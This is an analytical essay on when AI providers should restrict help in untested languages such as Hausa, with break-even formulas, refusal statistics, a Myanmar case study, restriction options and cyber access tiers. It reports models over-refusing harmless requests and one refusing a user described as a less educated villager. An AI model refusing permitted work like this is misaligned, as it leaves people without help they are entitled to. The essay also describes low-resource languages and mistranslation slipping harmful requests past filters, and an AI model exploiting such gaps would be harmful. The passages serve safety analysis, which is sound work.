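The failure rate above which a provider should withhold help equals the benefit of a useful answer divided by the sum of that benefit and the harm done by a harmful answer. Nobody can measure the ratio of harm to benefit precisely, but every decision to give or withhold help implies an estimate of it. A provider that withholds help at a failure rate of 1 percent treats a harmful answer as at least 99 times as bad as a useful answer is good.

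The automated judge in the earlier example gave the provider an estimated range of 0 to 3.4 percent. Each answer has a net benefit of 1 at 0 percent and a net loss of about 0.4 at 3.4 percent. The provider could defend either decision on this evidence.

If it thinks the two rates are equally likely, it should serve the language, because the average gain is 0.3 per answer. But if it found out the true rate first, it would serve the language only if that rate were 0 percent, and the average gain would rise to 0.5 per question. Better testing is therefore worth about 0.2 per question, or as much as 200,000 useful answers over a million questions.

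The test is fairly small. If fluent speakers grade a little over 120 answers and find none harmful, the provider can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 2.4 percent. But the provider should plan to grade several hundred, because a model with a true rate of 1 percent, which is good enough to serve, has about a 70 percent chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 120.

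The rule assumes that people who get no answer from the model end up no better or worse off. Suppose instead that one in ten of them asks a small model that gives harmful answers a quarter of the time, roughly as the small models in the Hausa medical study did. Each of these people loses about 9 on average, so turning everyone away causes an average loss of about 0.9 per question, and the threshold for serving the language rises from 2.4 to 4.7 percent. If one in ten instead went to a nurse whose advice was worth as much as a useful answer, the threshold would fall only to 2.2 percent. A provider should therefore find out where people go when they can't get an answer from its model, and especially whether they turn to something worse.

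For misuse, the relevant rate is the share of all requests that end in a harmful answer. GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers to 41 percent of malicious prompts in Yoruba. If one real request in a hundred were malicious, about 0.4 percent of all its answers would be harmful, well under the threshold of 2.4 percent. But if the harm from each of those answers were 1,000 instead of 40, the threshold would be 0.1 percent, and the provider should not offer the same model.

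### Giving more weight to people who have less

Many speakers of untested languages are poor, and some philosophers hold that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. A provider that agrees might multiply every benefit and harm to these speakers by, say, 1.5.

For the malaria question, this changes nothing. The same family gets the benefit of a good answer and suffers the harm of a bad one, so the weight multiplies both sides and cancels:

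$$1.5(1-p) > 1.5 \times 40p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{1}{41} \approx 2.4\%$$

If the harm falls on better-off people elsewhere, the weight applies only to the benefit:

$$1.5(1-p) > 40p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{1.5}{41.5} \approx 3.6\%$$

The whole range from 0 to 3.4 percent is now below the threshold, so the provider should serve the language without waiting for a better test.

The weight can also count against serving a language. If the harm falls on a persecuted minority who live among the speakers and are much worse off than they are, the weight applies to the harm, and the threshold drops to 1 in 61, or about 1.6 percent. A provider that cites its users' poverty as a reason to serve them should first check whether the people at risk are even poorer.

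### Harms too large to rule out by testing

Now suppose that one harmful answer does a million times as much harm as one helpful answer does good, a ratio that may still be too low for help that enables an attack with mass casualties. The threshold is then about one harmful answer in a million. By the rule of three, the provider would need about three million answers with none harmful to show that its model was below that threshold. If an expert spent one minute on each answer, the grading would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one person.

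Real tests are much smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the released version has safeguards against this. To test the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, one outside company sent it more than 6,500 requests and another sent more than 6,700. Even if those 13,200 requests had been a random sample and none had exposed a weakness, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 4,400, a limit more than 200 times too high.

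A bigger sample wouldn't settle the matter either, because attackers search for requests on which the safeguards fail and can keep trying after each refusal.

English has the same problem as Hausa, because the provider would need three million clean answers there too and doesn't have them. If it restricted every language where it couldn't demonstrate a rate of one in a million, it would have to restrict all of them. Confidence that a model won't help cause a catastrophe has to come from other sources, such as knowledge of what the model can do, several independent layers of safeguards, and limits on who can use its most dangerous abilities.

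Singling out one language is therefore justified only with evidence that the safeguards are weaker in that language than in English, which a modest test can provide. If filters blocked 99 percent of weapons requests in English and 60 percent in Hausa (again, invented figures), testing a hundred requests in each language would almost certainly reveal the gap. The provider would then have good reason to block such requests more strictly in Hausa until it had repaired the filters. Ordinary speakers would lose little, although stricter blocking might also catch a farmer asking about pesticides or a nurse asking about an infectious disease.

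Restricting help in one language, such as Hausa, would achieve little because attackers can switch to another language with weak filters. The provider would have to address all such languages at once. Weak safeguards against weapons requests also don't justify refusing to answer a mother's question about malaria.

### What people lose

The value of a useful answer is also hard to measure. The number of questions sent to the Kenyan maternity service doesn't measure how many women or babies were healthier because of the replies. To measure the benefit, a provider would need to compare the health, harvests or school results of people without good English who had a chatbot with those of similar people who didn't. Tests of accuracy and refusals don't measure this difference, so both the 1 and the 40 in the break-even rule are judgements.

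Ratings of answer quality give a partial picture. Pakzad and Nissani wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, and put them to three models in English and Farsi. One of the two, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of migration, scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Model | English | Farsi |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 |
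| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 |

All three models did worse in Farsi, but their Farsi answers still scored well above the middle of the scale. A provider that withheld Farsi because of this gap would take away mostly decent answers. However, an average can hide a few dangerous answers, and these scores come from one person rating answers to 30 questions.

Pakzad and Nissani also write that displaced people often hesitate to ask humanitarian organisations' own chatbots sensitive questions, and instead ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Without a general chatbot, these users may not ask anyone.

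Peppin and colleagues point out that answers in many non-Latin scripts are already slower and more expensive than answers in English, because models break the same text into more pieces.

Models also withhold help through over-refusal, even when no one has deliberately restricted them. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took harmful prompts in 60 languages and replaced the dangerous details with innocent ones. On average, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8 percent of the resulting harmless prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5 percent. Yet each complied with only 0.4 percent of the translated harmful prompts. On this test, GPT-OSS users lost much more help than Qwen users and got no extra protection. If a harmful answer does 40 times as much harm as a useful answer does good, refusing 31.8 percent of harmless requests does as much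 damage as giving harmful answers about 0.8 percent of the time.

The true rates of over-refusal are probably lower. Safety experts fluent in the languages agreed only 65 percent of the time that a prompt was harmless, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

Anthropic's latest published figures are much better. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 percent of harmless requests on the company's own website and none when testers used the model without the website's instructions. But Anthropic tested refusals in seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian) and reports only the average. In its tests of general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, the model averaged 94 percent, so it evidently knows a lot in languages for which Anthropic has published no refusal rate. Refusal rates can differ sharply between languages and can change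 quickly, as they did after the Hausa safety training by Lemofouet and colleagues.

### Asking in English instead

If a model won't answer in Hausa, some people will try again in whatever English they have. A study from MIT suggests that they may get worse answers than fluent speakers do. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the person asking, and varied that person's education, English and country of origin. They used 817 questions that tested common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

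On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the person was described as less educated or as a non-native speaker, and accuracy dropped most when the person was both. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and for GPT-4 they were small enough to be due to chance.

Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11 percent of the time when the user was described as a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6 percent when no description was given. The other two models showed no such increase. Claude refused one question on the grounds that it seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to withhold an answer from someone it might mislead, even though the model gave other people the correct answer to the same question. A provider that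 restricts help in an unverified language to protect its speakers is reasoning in much the same way, and could make the same mistake of withholding correct answers.

The models tested are now old, every question was in English, and most of the user descriptions were invented and somewhat exaggerated. People rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, though many chatbots now remember details from earlier conversations. The study is still a reason to test how a current model treats people who write poor English before assuming that English is a safe fallback for them.

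### Facebook in Myanmar

The strongest case for restriction comes from Facebook in Myanmar. In 2012, only 1.1 percent of people there used the internet. By 2018, Facebook had 18 million users in the country, about a third of the population, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. In 2014 the company had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. One worker at a review centre in Manila, where nobody spoke Burmese, told Reuters that reviewers faced with possible hate speech would simply reply that they didn't know the language.

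Much of the hatred on Facebook targeted the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. In 2017 the country's military attacked them, killing civilians and burning hundreds of villages. The following year, United Nations investigators concluded that social media had played a "significant" role and that Facebook had been a "useful instrument" for spreading hate (Euronews, 2018; *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, Opinio Juris, 2018). The investigators also described decades of discrimination and abuse that began long before Facebook arrived, and held the military responsible for the crimes.

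An assessment commissioned by Facebook found that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Warofka (2018) accepted this finding on the company's behalf in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. By then Facebook had 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. Of the hate speech posts it acted on, the share it found before users reported them had risen from 13 to 63 percent in under a year. This figure doesn't show how many posts Facebook missed.

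Facebook grew very fast in a language it could barely monitor, and built a large team of reviewers only after the disaster. A provider could reasonably conclude that it should limit its growth in a language until it has reviewers who can read that language.

Facebook lacked information, but it also received repeated warnings from local activists between 2012 and 2017, some in person at its headquarters (Amnesty International, 2022). In July 2014, a false post accusing two Muslim men of rape set off deadly riots in Mandalay, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. From then on, at the latest, the company was dealing with a known danger. Myanmar is therefore stronger evidence for acting on warnings than for restricting help in every untested language.

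More reviewers might not have been enough either. Facebook's ranking software favoured posts that provoked a reaction. According to Amnesty International's findings, reported in Fortune (2022), over 70 percent of one hateful video's views came from automatic suggestions to people who had been watching something else. Activists persuaded Facebook to offer stickers for objecting to hateful posts, but the software counted the stickers as interest and showed the posts to more people. Amnesty concluded that moderation alone could not solve a problem that Facebook's ranking system was making worse.

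The problem has continued since the hiring. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 hateful posts on Facebook, more than half of them aimed at the Rohingya. Over half disappeared before the organisation reported any of them, and over a third were still online after a month. The organisation found the posts through keyword searches and referrals, so these proportions may not hold for all hate speech in the country.

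### How far the lesson applies to chatbots

A chatbot normally gives its answer only to the person who asked. Someone could use it to write hateful posts in Burmese, but they would still need a social network to spread the posts, and the network's operator could block them. Weak safeguards against incitement are therefore probably less dangerous in a chatbot than in a network that promotes what people post.

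A chatbot's provider also has more control than Facebook did. Facebook had to judge what millions of people wrote, whereas the provider can change how its own model responds to a topic. It can have the model refuse to write propaganda against the Rohingya but still answer questions about fevers and crops. The provider, like Facebook, has options between full service and none.

Chatbots are worse than social media in that their harm is harder for outsiders to see. Activists in Myanmar could see hateful posts on Facebook and warn the company about them. Only the user sees a chatbot's wrong answer about a malaria dose, and the user may never find out that it was wrong. The evidence of harm from chatbots in Hausa, Yoruba and Farsi comes from researchers' tests, not from records of people who were hurt. Such records would be scarce even if the harm were common, because a provider without Hausa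 reviewers has nobody to read a complaint in Hausa. A provider therefore shouldn't take a lack of complaints as a sign that its model is safe.

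## Choosing the form of a restriction

A provider that decides to limit its model in Hausa can do anything from showing a warning beside the answer to refusing to answer in Hausa at all. Most of the useful options lie in between, and the right one depends on the harm. A filter that stops weapons requests doesn't help a mother with a feverish child. A warning might help her, but an attacker would ignore it. Instead of restricting by language, the provider could also restrict by who the user is or send risky requests to a weaker model.

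### Warnings

With a warning, the mother sees the usual answer and a notice that nobody has checked it. This takes very little work, because a fluent speaker and a doctor can write the notice once. Since they write it, the notice is reliable even if the model isn't.

Whether it helps depends on which answers it leads people to ignore. Suppose again that a harmful answer costs 40 times what a useful one is worth. If people ignore a share *u* of the useful answers and a share *h* of the harmful ones, serving the language is worthwhile when

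$$(1-u)(1-p) > 40(1-h)\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{1-u}{(1-u) + 40(1-h)}$$

A vague notice that the answer may contain mistakes doesn't help the mother tell a good dose from a bad one. She will ignore both about equally often, so *u* equals *h*, the terms cancel, and the threshold stays at 2.4 percent. The notice could instead tell her to go to hospital if her child can't drink, whatever the chatbot advises. If that prevented half of the harm and put people off only a tenth of the useful answers (both figures are invented), the threshold would rise to 4.3 percent.

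The provider should attach the warning rather than rely on the model to add it. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes Anthropic research in which Claude tended to carry out requests in Indonesian without mentioning its uncertainty. Warnings do not address misuse.

### "Unsupported" labels

A label in the documentation is aimed at companies that build products on a model. The mother never sees it.

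Meta's model card for Llama 4, *Model Information* (2025), restricts use by language. Pre-training covered 200 languages, but the card lists only 12 as supported: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Meta defines use in languages "beyond those explicitly referenced as supported in this model card" as out of scope. Developers may train the model further for other languages, but must then make sure its use is safe. Microsoft's catalogue entry for one of the Llama 4 models, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, repeats the exclusion.

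The label doesn't stop the model from answering in Hausa. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* suggests standing instructions for Llama 4 that name the 12 languages and then tell the model to reply in whatever language the user speaks. A developer who copies these instructions does nothing to stop the model from answering in the other 188 languages.

For a model that anyone can download, Meta has few alternatives to a label. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company can't see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model unless somebody sends it the text. Meta therefore can't attach a notice to a reply or hand a conversation to a nurse. A clinic choosing a model for a Hausa service can at least learn from a label that it will have to do its own testing, but only if it reads the label.

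### Extra caution on named topics

Under this restriction, the mother can get help with a letter or a recipe, but if she asks about malaria tablets, the reply lists the danger signs and advises her to see a pharmacist or nurse, without giving a dose. The provider can have a doctor and a fluent speaker prepare fixed answers to the most common medical questions instead of leaving the model to write them. These answers may be more useful to her than a refusal.

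The same approach suits requests for help with weapons. In both cases the provider needs software that recognises the topic in Hausa, and such software may not exist or may not work.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails to companies that build on AI models. In *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS warns that the guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages and urges customers to test them in the languages they need. Support depends on the filter. In the broader of the two service tiers, the general filters for harmful content cover dozens of languages, including Swahili and Javanese, but not Hausa, Igbo, Amharic or Zulu. All four are on the list for "denied topics", a filter that blocks subjects the customer has chosen. AWS says it has tested that filter in these languages but not tuned it for them. Yoruba is on neither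 list.

A company with a Hausa chatbot could use AWS's filter to block questions about doses, yet have no working general filter. It would still need to measure how often AWS's filter makes mistakes, because AWS's list gives no error rates. A filter that is too broad will also block a student's question about how malaria drugs work.

### Answering through translation

A provider can also translate the mother's question into English, have the model answer it with all its English safeguards, and translate the answer back into Hausa. If the translation is good, she gets an answer that the model wrote in the language where people have tested it most.

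Writing the answer in English and then translating it also makes checking easier. Few people can judge medical advice in Hausa, but a doctor can check the English answer and a bilingual speaker without medical training can check whether the Hausa matches it, so the provider doesn't need one person with both skills.

The weak point of answering through English is the translation. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021), volunteers judged 400 translations of hospital discharge instructions. The overall meaning survived in 94 percent of the Spanish translations and 55 percent of the Armenian ones. Answering through English takes two translations. If both directions were equally good and their errors independent, the meaning would survive both about 88 percent of the time in Spanish and 30 percent in Armenian.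 Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2021, and many errors are harmless, but a wrong number in a dose can harm a patient.

Translation errors can also let a dangerous request past an English filter, for example by turning illegal drugs into medicine, as happened in the Bengali test prompt.

Local context gets lost too. Kanepajs and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* that telling a model to "think in English", a related and cheaper method, may make it safer but less effective when the answer depends on that context. A Hausa word for an illness may have no exact English equivalent, and an English answer may be useful only to someone with a pharmacy nearby.

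The case for translation is weaker with the best models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each model's score on a general knowledge test in other languages as a percentage of its English score. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5 percent and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0 percent, so translation could recover some lost knowledge for Haiku but hardly any for Fable. The test doesn't measure safeguards, though, and a model that knows the facts in Yoruba may still have weaker safeguards in that language.

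When the worry is misuse, the provider can run the English filter on a translated copy of the request and let the model answer the original directly. A mistranslation might cause the filter to miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, but it could not change the dose the mother reads.

### Handing over to a person

Some questions are too urgent or too individual for any of this. For these, the chatbot can tell the mother that a nurse will reply, or give her a number to call. The Kenyan maternity service works partly this way, using software to identify women who may need immediate care.

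A provider may be able to afford nurses to handle questions on a restricted topic if the topic is narrow enough. Suppose Hausa speakers send a million questions a year and one in 50 is about a sick child. At five minutes each, those 20,000 questions would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job. Because children also get sick at night, the provider would need four or five nurses to have someone always on duty.

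Passing messages to a nurse also needs software that recognises when a Hausa message describes a sick child. It fails badly if the software misses the message or nobody replies. A mother who is waiting for a nurse may not look for help elsewhere. If the provider can't guarantee a quick answer, it is better to give her the number of a local clinic that has agreed to take the calls. People with something to hide from the authorities, such as some asylum seekers, may also prefer a machine.

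### Delaying a feature

Speakers of a language usually lose least when a provider withholds a feature they have never had. For example, a provider may offer a voice mode or an image generator in English a few months before offering it in Hausa.

Google often launches in this way, but the order of languages isn't always a safety decision. *How we've created a helpful and responsible Bard experience for teens* (Doshi, 2023) announced that teenagers in most countries could use Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in English, with other languages to follow. Google had consulted child-safety experts and trained Bard to recognise topics unsuitable for young people, but it did not say that these protections were why it started in English. They may have been, but the public evidence shows only a staged launch of a product with safety features.

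Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, also began in English. TechFinitive's *Google introduces more languages to Gemini Live* quotes a product manager who described the expansion to more than 40 languages as giving people access, not as ending a safety restriction.

When Google added languages to the Gemini assistant in its office software, it let users generate images in those languages, but not images of people, according to Suitebriar's *Use Gemini in the side panel of Workspace apps*. Leaving out one sensitive kind of image looks like caution, but the notice gives no reason, so this narrower restriction is harder to classify.

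A delay suits a feature that creates a new risk, such as a voice mode that could imitate people. It is less suitable for a feature users already depend on in other languages. A delay can also easily become permanent if nobody sets a date to review it.

### Refusing the language

Under the strictest restriction, the chatbot answers every Hausa message by saying that it isn't available in Hausa. If the software recognises the language, this prevents harmful answers in Hausa, but also all the useful ones. Some people will try again in English, and others will turn to a worse model.

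If a provider restricts help in a language, it should at least tell people why. In *Error in Vertex AI Text-bison & Chat-bison model*, a post on Google's forum, KannanG03 asked why an older model kept saying that it was only a language model and couldn't help. The reply to the post listed three usual causes: a poor prompt, a language or location that Google didn't yet support, and a safety filter. A Hausa speaker who got the model's message could reasonably have thought her question was improper.

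In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a provider cutting off a capability entirely in one language, although providers had curtailed image generation and singing. App developers have since documented such a case with an AI model that Apple offers them, which runs on the user's own device. In November 2025, one complained on Apple's forum, in *Foundation Models unavailable for millions of users due to device language restriction*, that the model didn't work at all on an iPhone set to Catalan. In *Apple Intelligence language*, another described the same problem and added that requests in Spanish and English were blocked too, even when the user had chosen one of those languages inside the app.

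An Apple engineer confirmed in the thread *Erorr* that the model supports the same languages as Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, but gave no reason for the limit. The limit may reflect which languages Apple has finished preparing. There is still no well-documented case of a provider refusing a whole language because it could not check its model's safety in that language.

Meta has come closest to restricting languages for safety reasons. Its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for Llama 3.1, advises developers to add filters that block unsupported languages, because the model may not have had adequate safety training in them. AWS also warns about safety, but leaves the customer to decide what to do.

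More recent documentation tends to describe what models can do in many languages and gives less information about where they are safe. Anthropic writes that Claude works in most of the world's languages that use standard Unicode characters, and that its abilities extend beyond the 15 languages in its table. It advises customers to test the languages they need, but the table contains no safety scores. Google now lists Amharic among the languages that all Gemini models can understand and respond in, though it was not among the 38 in an earlier list for developers, *Available languages*. The capabilities list in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the documentation for a downloadable model released in August 2026, mentions training data from more than 100 languages without separating supported languages from the rest.

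### How software identifies a language

Nearly all of these restrictions depend on software that recognises Hausa when it sees it. Many such programs, including the widely used fastText, work roughly as follows:

1. The program removes links, emoji and other material that reveals little about the language.
2. It cuts the words into short overlapping sequences of letters. *Zazzabi*, a Hausa word for fever, gives *zaz*, *azz*, *zza*, *zab* and *abi*.
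3. It looks up a list of numbers for each sequence, which it learned from texts that somebody had already labelled by language, and averages the lists.
4. From this average it calculates a score *s* for every language it knows.
5. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks the highest.

The last step uses the formula

$$P(L \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{s_L}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where *L* is one language and the sum runs over all of them. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a program that has never seen a language will assign it to something else. The provider can tell the program to answer "unknown" when the highest probability is too low, but a program can be confident and wrong.

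Dialects cause errors because the labelled texts are mostly in a standard written form. For many small languages, much of the text is religious, such as Bible translations, and differs in style from what people write to a chatbot. Spelling can also cause errors. Standard Hausa has hooked letters such as *ɓ*, which help distinguish it from other languages, but someone typing on an ordinary phone keyboard is likely to write *zazzabi* instead of *zazzaɓi*.

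Many people also mix languages. A Nigerian user might start a sentence in English and finish it in Hausa, and a program that has to choose one language for the whole sentence will mislabel part of it. Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, tested three approaches to labelling mixed sentences and concluded that none was adequate.

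Romanised writing removes the most obvious clue to a text's language, its alphabet. Hindi in its own script is easy to tell from English, but millions of people type it in Latin letters with no fixed spelling. AWS lists Hindi in Latin script separately and supports it for denied topics but not for general content filters, so a user can move from a supported to an unsupported category by changing keyboards. Anthropic recommends the native script for the best results.

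Closely related languages share most of their letter sequences. A short message in Nigerian Pidgin can look like English, and one in Bosnian may be identical to the same message in Croatian. In such cases even a fluent reader could not tell which language the user was using.

### Good test scores and bad results

Language identification programs can score well in tests but perform badly in use. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained programs to recognise up to 1,629 languages. On test sentences, the programs did about as well as earlier ones, which had averaged more than 90 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed texts and false labels. The team then used the programs to collect text from the web and had people check it. For many low-resource languages, only about 5 percent of the text was in the right language.

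This happened partly because the web contains so much more English than, say, Twi. Even if a program mistakes only a tiny share of English pages for Twi, those pages can outnumber the real Twi pages. Caswell and colleagues used better programs and word lists for filtering, which raised the typical share of correct text from 5.5 to 71.2 percent but still left more than a quarter of it wrong.

Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) extended coverage to 1,665 languages in *GlotLID*. Their program did better than four established ones on overall accuracy and false labels taken together, but it still had trouble with closely related languages and with text from large languages ending up among text from small ones. *CommonLID* (2026), a newer test of web text in 109 languages labeled by human readers, suggests that the problem persists. It evaluated eight popular programs and found that the usual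 tests overstate accuracy for many languages.

These measurements are of web pages. A chatbot has some advantages because it can look at the whole conversation, ask users which language they are writing in, or have the large model identify it. But many messages are only a few words long, which makes their language harder to identify.

### Restricting the neighbours by mistake

The same imbalance can affect people as well as web pages. Suppose that a provider restricts a language with 1 million users, and that a closely related language, which it has tested and found safe, has 40 million. The identification software recognises 95 percent of messages in the restricted language and wrongly assigns 2 percent of messages in the neighbouring one to it. (All of these figures are invented.) If everyone sends one message, the restriction affects

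$$0.95 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 950{,}000$$

people as intended, and

$$0.02 \times 40{,}000{,}000 = 800{,}000$$

by mistake. Nearly half of the people who meet the restriction don't speak the language it was meant for, although the software was right 98 percent of the time about the larger group.

The number of people wrongly restricted over time depends on how the errors are distributed. If errors are random and each person sends 20 messages, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. About 13 million speakers of the neighbouring language would then be restricted at least once, though most would only have to rephrase a question. If the errors always affect the same people, perhaps because their dialect resembles the restricted language, only 800,000 are affected, but they lose the help every time. This second pattern harms each affected person more and is harder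 to notice in an average.

The provider can require the software to be more certain of the language before applying the restriction. Suppose this cuts false labels to 0.2 percent, but the software then recognises only 70 percent of messages in the restricted language. The restriction would mistakenly affect 80,000 people instead of 800,000, while 300,000 speakers of the restricted language would get the full service. The provider can accept many false labels if the restriction is a warning, because an unnecessary warning does little harm, but even 80,000 may be too many if it is a refusal.

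Apple uses the device's language setting instead of guessing the language from the text, but this means that someone whose device is set to Catalan cannot use the model even when writing in Spanish, which Apple supports. It would be better to ask people which language they want to use and let them correct their answer, at least when the aim is to protect them. This would not work against attackers, because they would give a false answer.

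### Declining when unsure

A provider can avoid language identification by having the model decline to answer individual questions when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. The model, or a separate program, gives each draft answer a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the user gets a refusal or a referral. The mother asking in Hausa, like an English speaker, would get a dose only when the model was sure of it.

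Having a model decline only the cases it is least certain about seems fairer than restricting a language, but it can make unfairness worse. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this approach on five datasets of images and text. Declining the least certain cases raised average accuracy but often widened the gap between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell as the model declined more often.

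An invented example shows how this can happen. A model answers 1,000 questions in each of two languages, and the provider applies the same confidence threshold to both:

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers at first | 950 and 50 | 700 and 300 |
| Right answers declined | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong answers declined | 40 | 100 |
| Share of questions declined | 14% | 50% |
| Accuracy before | 95% | 70% |
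| Accuracy of the remaining answers | 98.8% | 60% |

In English, the model is usually unsure when it is wrong, so the confidence threshold removes 40 of its 50 mistakes and only 100 of its 950 correct answers. In Hausa, the model is often unsure when it is right and confident when it is wrong. Hausa speakers lose half of their answers, and the remaining ones are less accurate than before. The accuracy gap between the two languages grows from 25 percentage points to almost 39.

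Jones and colleagues proved that, for certain patterns of confidence, a model's accuracy on a group before it abstains determines whether declining more cases helps or hurts that group. When they first trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups, abstention helped every group. Their groups were not speakers of different languages, but *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem. Abstention methods developed for English performed up to 20.5 percent worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

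They then had the model comment on its proposed answer in several related languages before deciding whether to give it. This improved results in low-resource languages by up to 9.2 percent, which would not close the largest gaps. The models tested are now old, and current ones may estimate their own uncertainty better, but a provider can't assume they do so equally well in every language.

To remedy this, the provider could set a separate threshold for Hausa, but it would need Hausa answers that fluent speakers have marked right or wrong, and it would still have to identify the language. Abstention is therefore a useful addition for a provider that has done some testing, but it cannot replace the tests. It also does little about misuse, because a model can assign high confidence to a dangerous answer.

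### Which form suits which harm

A provider can combine several forms of restriction, for example by translating requests so that its weapons filter can check them, sending questions about sick children to a nurse, and leaving everything else unrestricted.

| Form | Harm it suits | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Wrong advice, where the notice names danger signs the user can recognise | Users ignore it, and it does not deter misuse |
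| "Unsupported" label | Harm through products that other companies build on the model | The model still answers, and users never see the label |
| Extra caution on named topics | Serious harm on a few recognisable subjects, such as drug doses or weapons | The filter misses the topic in that language or blocks harmless questions |
| Answering through translation | Wrong answers from a model that is much weaker in the language than in English | A translation error changes the question or the answer |
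| Translating a copy for the filter | Misuse that English filters would catch | A mistranslation hides the danger |
| Handing over to a person | Urgent harm to an individual | Nobody qualified replies in time |
| Delaying a feature | New risks from a feature that people do not yet rely on | The delay has no end date |
| Declining when unsure | Factual errors that the model can tell are doubtful | The model is confident and wrong, most often in weaker languages |
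| Refusing the language | Frequent and serious harm on most subjects | Users lose all help, or turn to a worse source |

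## Setting access by user instead of by language

The restrictions described so far apply to everyone who writes in Hausa. A provider could instead give full service to a clinic whose nurses can check the answers, and limited service to the general public. AI companies already set access by user for cybersecurity, because a model that helps a company find a security flaw in its own software can also help an attacker find it.

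### Differential access

Ee and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, use the term "differential access" for giving cyber defenders more of a risky capability than attackers can get. They describe three approaches:

- Promote access: the developer releases the capability openly and may even pay defenders to adopt it. This suits low-risk capabilities, including those that free models already match.
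- Manage access: the developer gives some users more than others, and checks who they are. This suits medium-risk capabilities.
- Deny by default: only a few selected defenders get the capability. This suits the most dangerous ones, such as a system that would let a small criminal group attack like a state.

The choice depends partly on how capable the model is. Ee and colleagues suggest using a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model is rated by its highest score, so one that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is rated 5. The developer also considers what it wants to protect and who is asking for access. Defenders rank higher if they can use the model securely and if many others depend on them.

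In their example of managed access, a maker of phone operating systems gets the model with almost no safeguards. A small security company can use it to show that a flaw can be exploited, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. Even under the strictest approach, they want some defenders to have access, because attackers may steal the model or wait for a free one that is nearly as good.

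### The cyber programmes of 2026

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with fairly tight limits on access. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, choosing ones where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

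The public got Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to the vetted partners, but it has filters for risky cybersecurity requests. When the filters block a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's head of product management gave the example of a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in code and would get an answer from Opus, teiss reports.

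Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers that security workers have been able to apply for since October. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), is divided into Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, account security, description of the work | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming flaws |
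| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Also background checks on staff and proof of expertise | Authorised attacks that test a system |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | In-depth review together with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity and intended use | Fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Red | Businesses | Review of the organisation | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialised ones |

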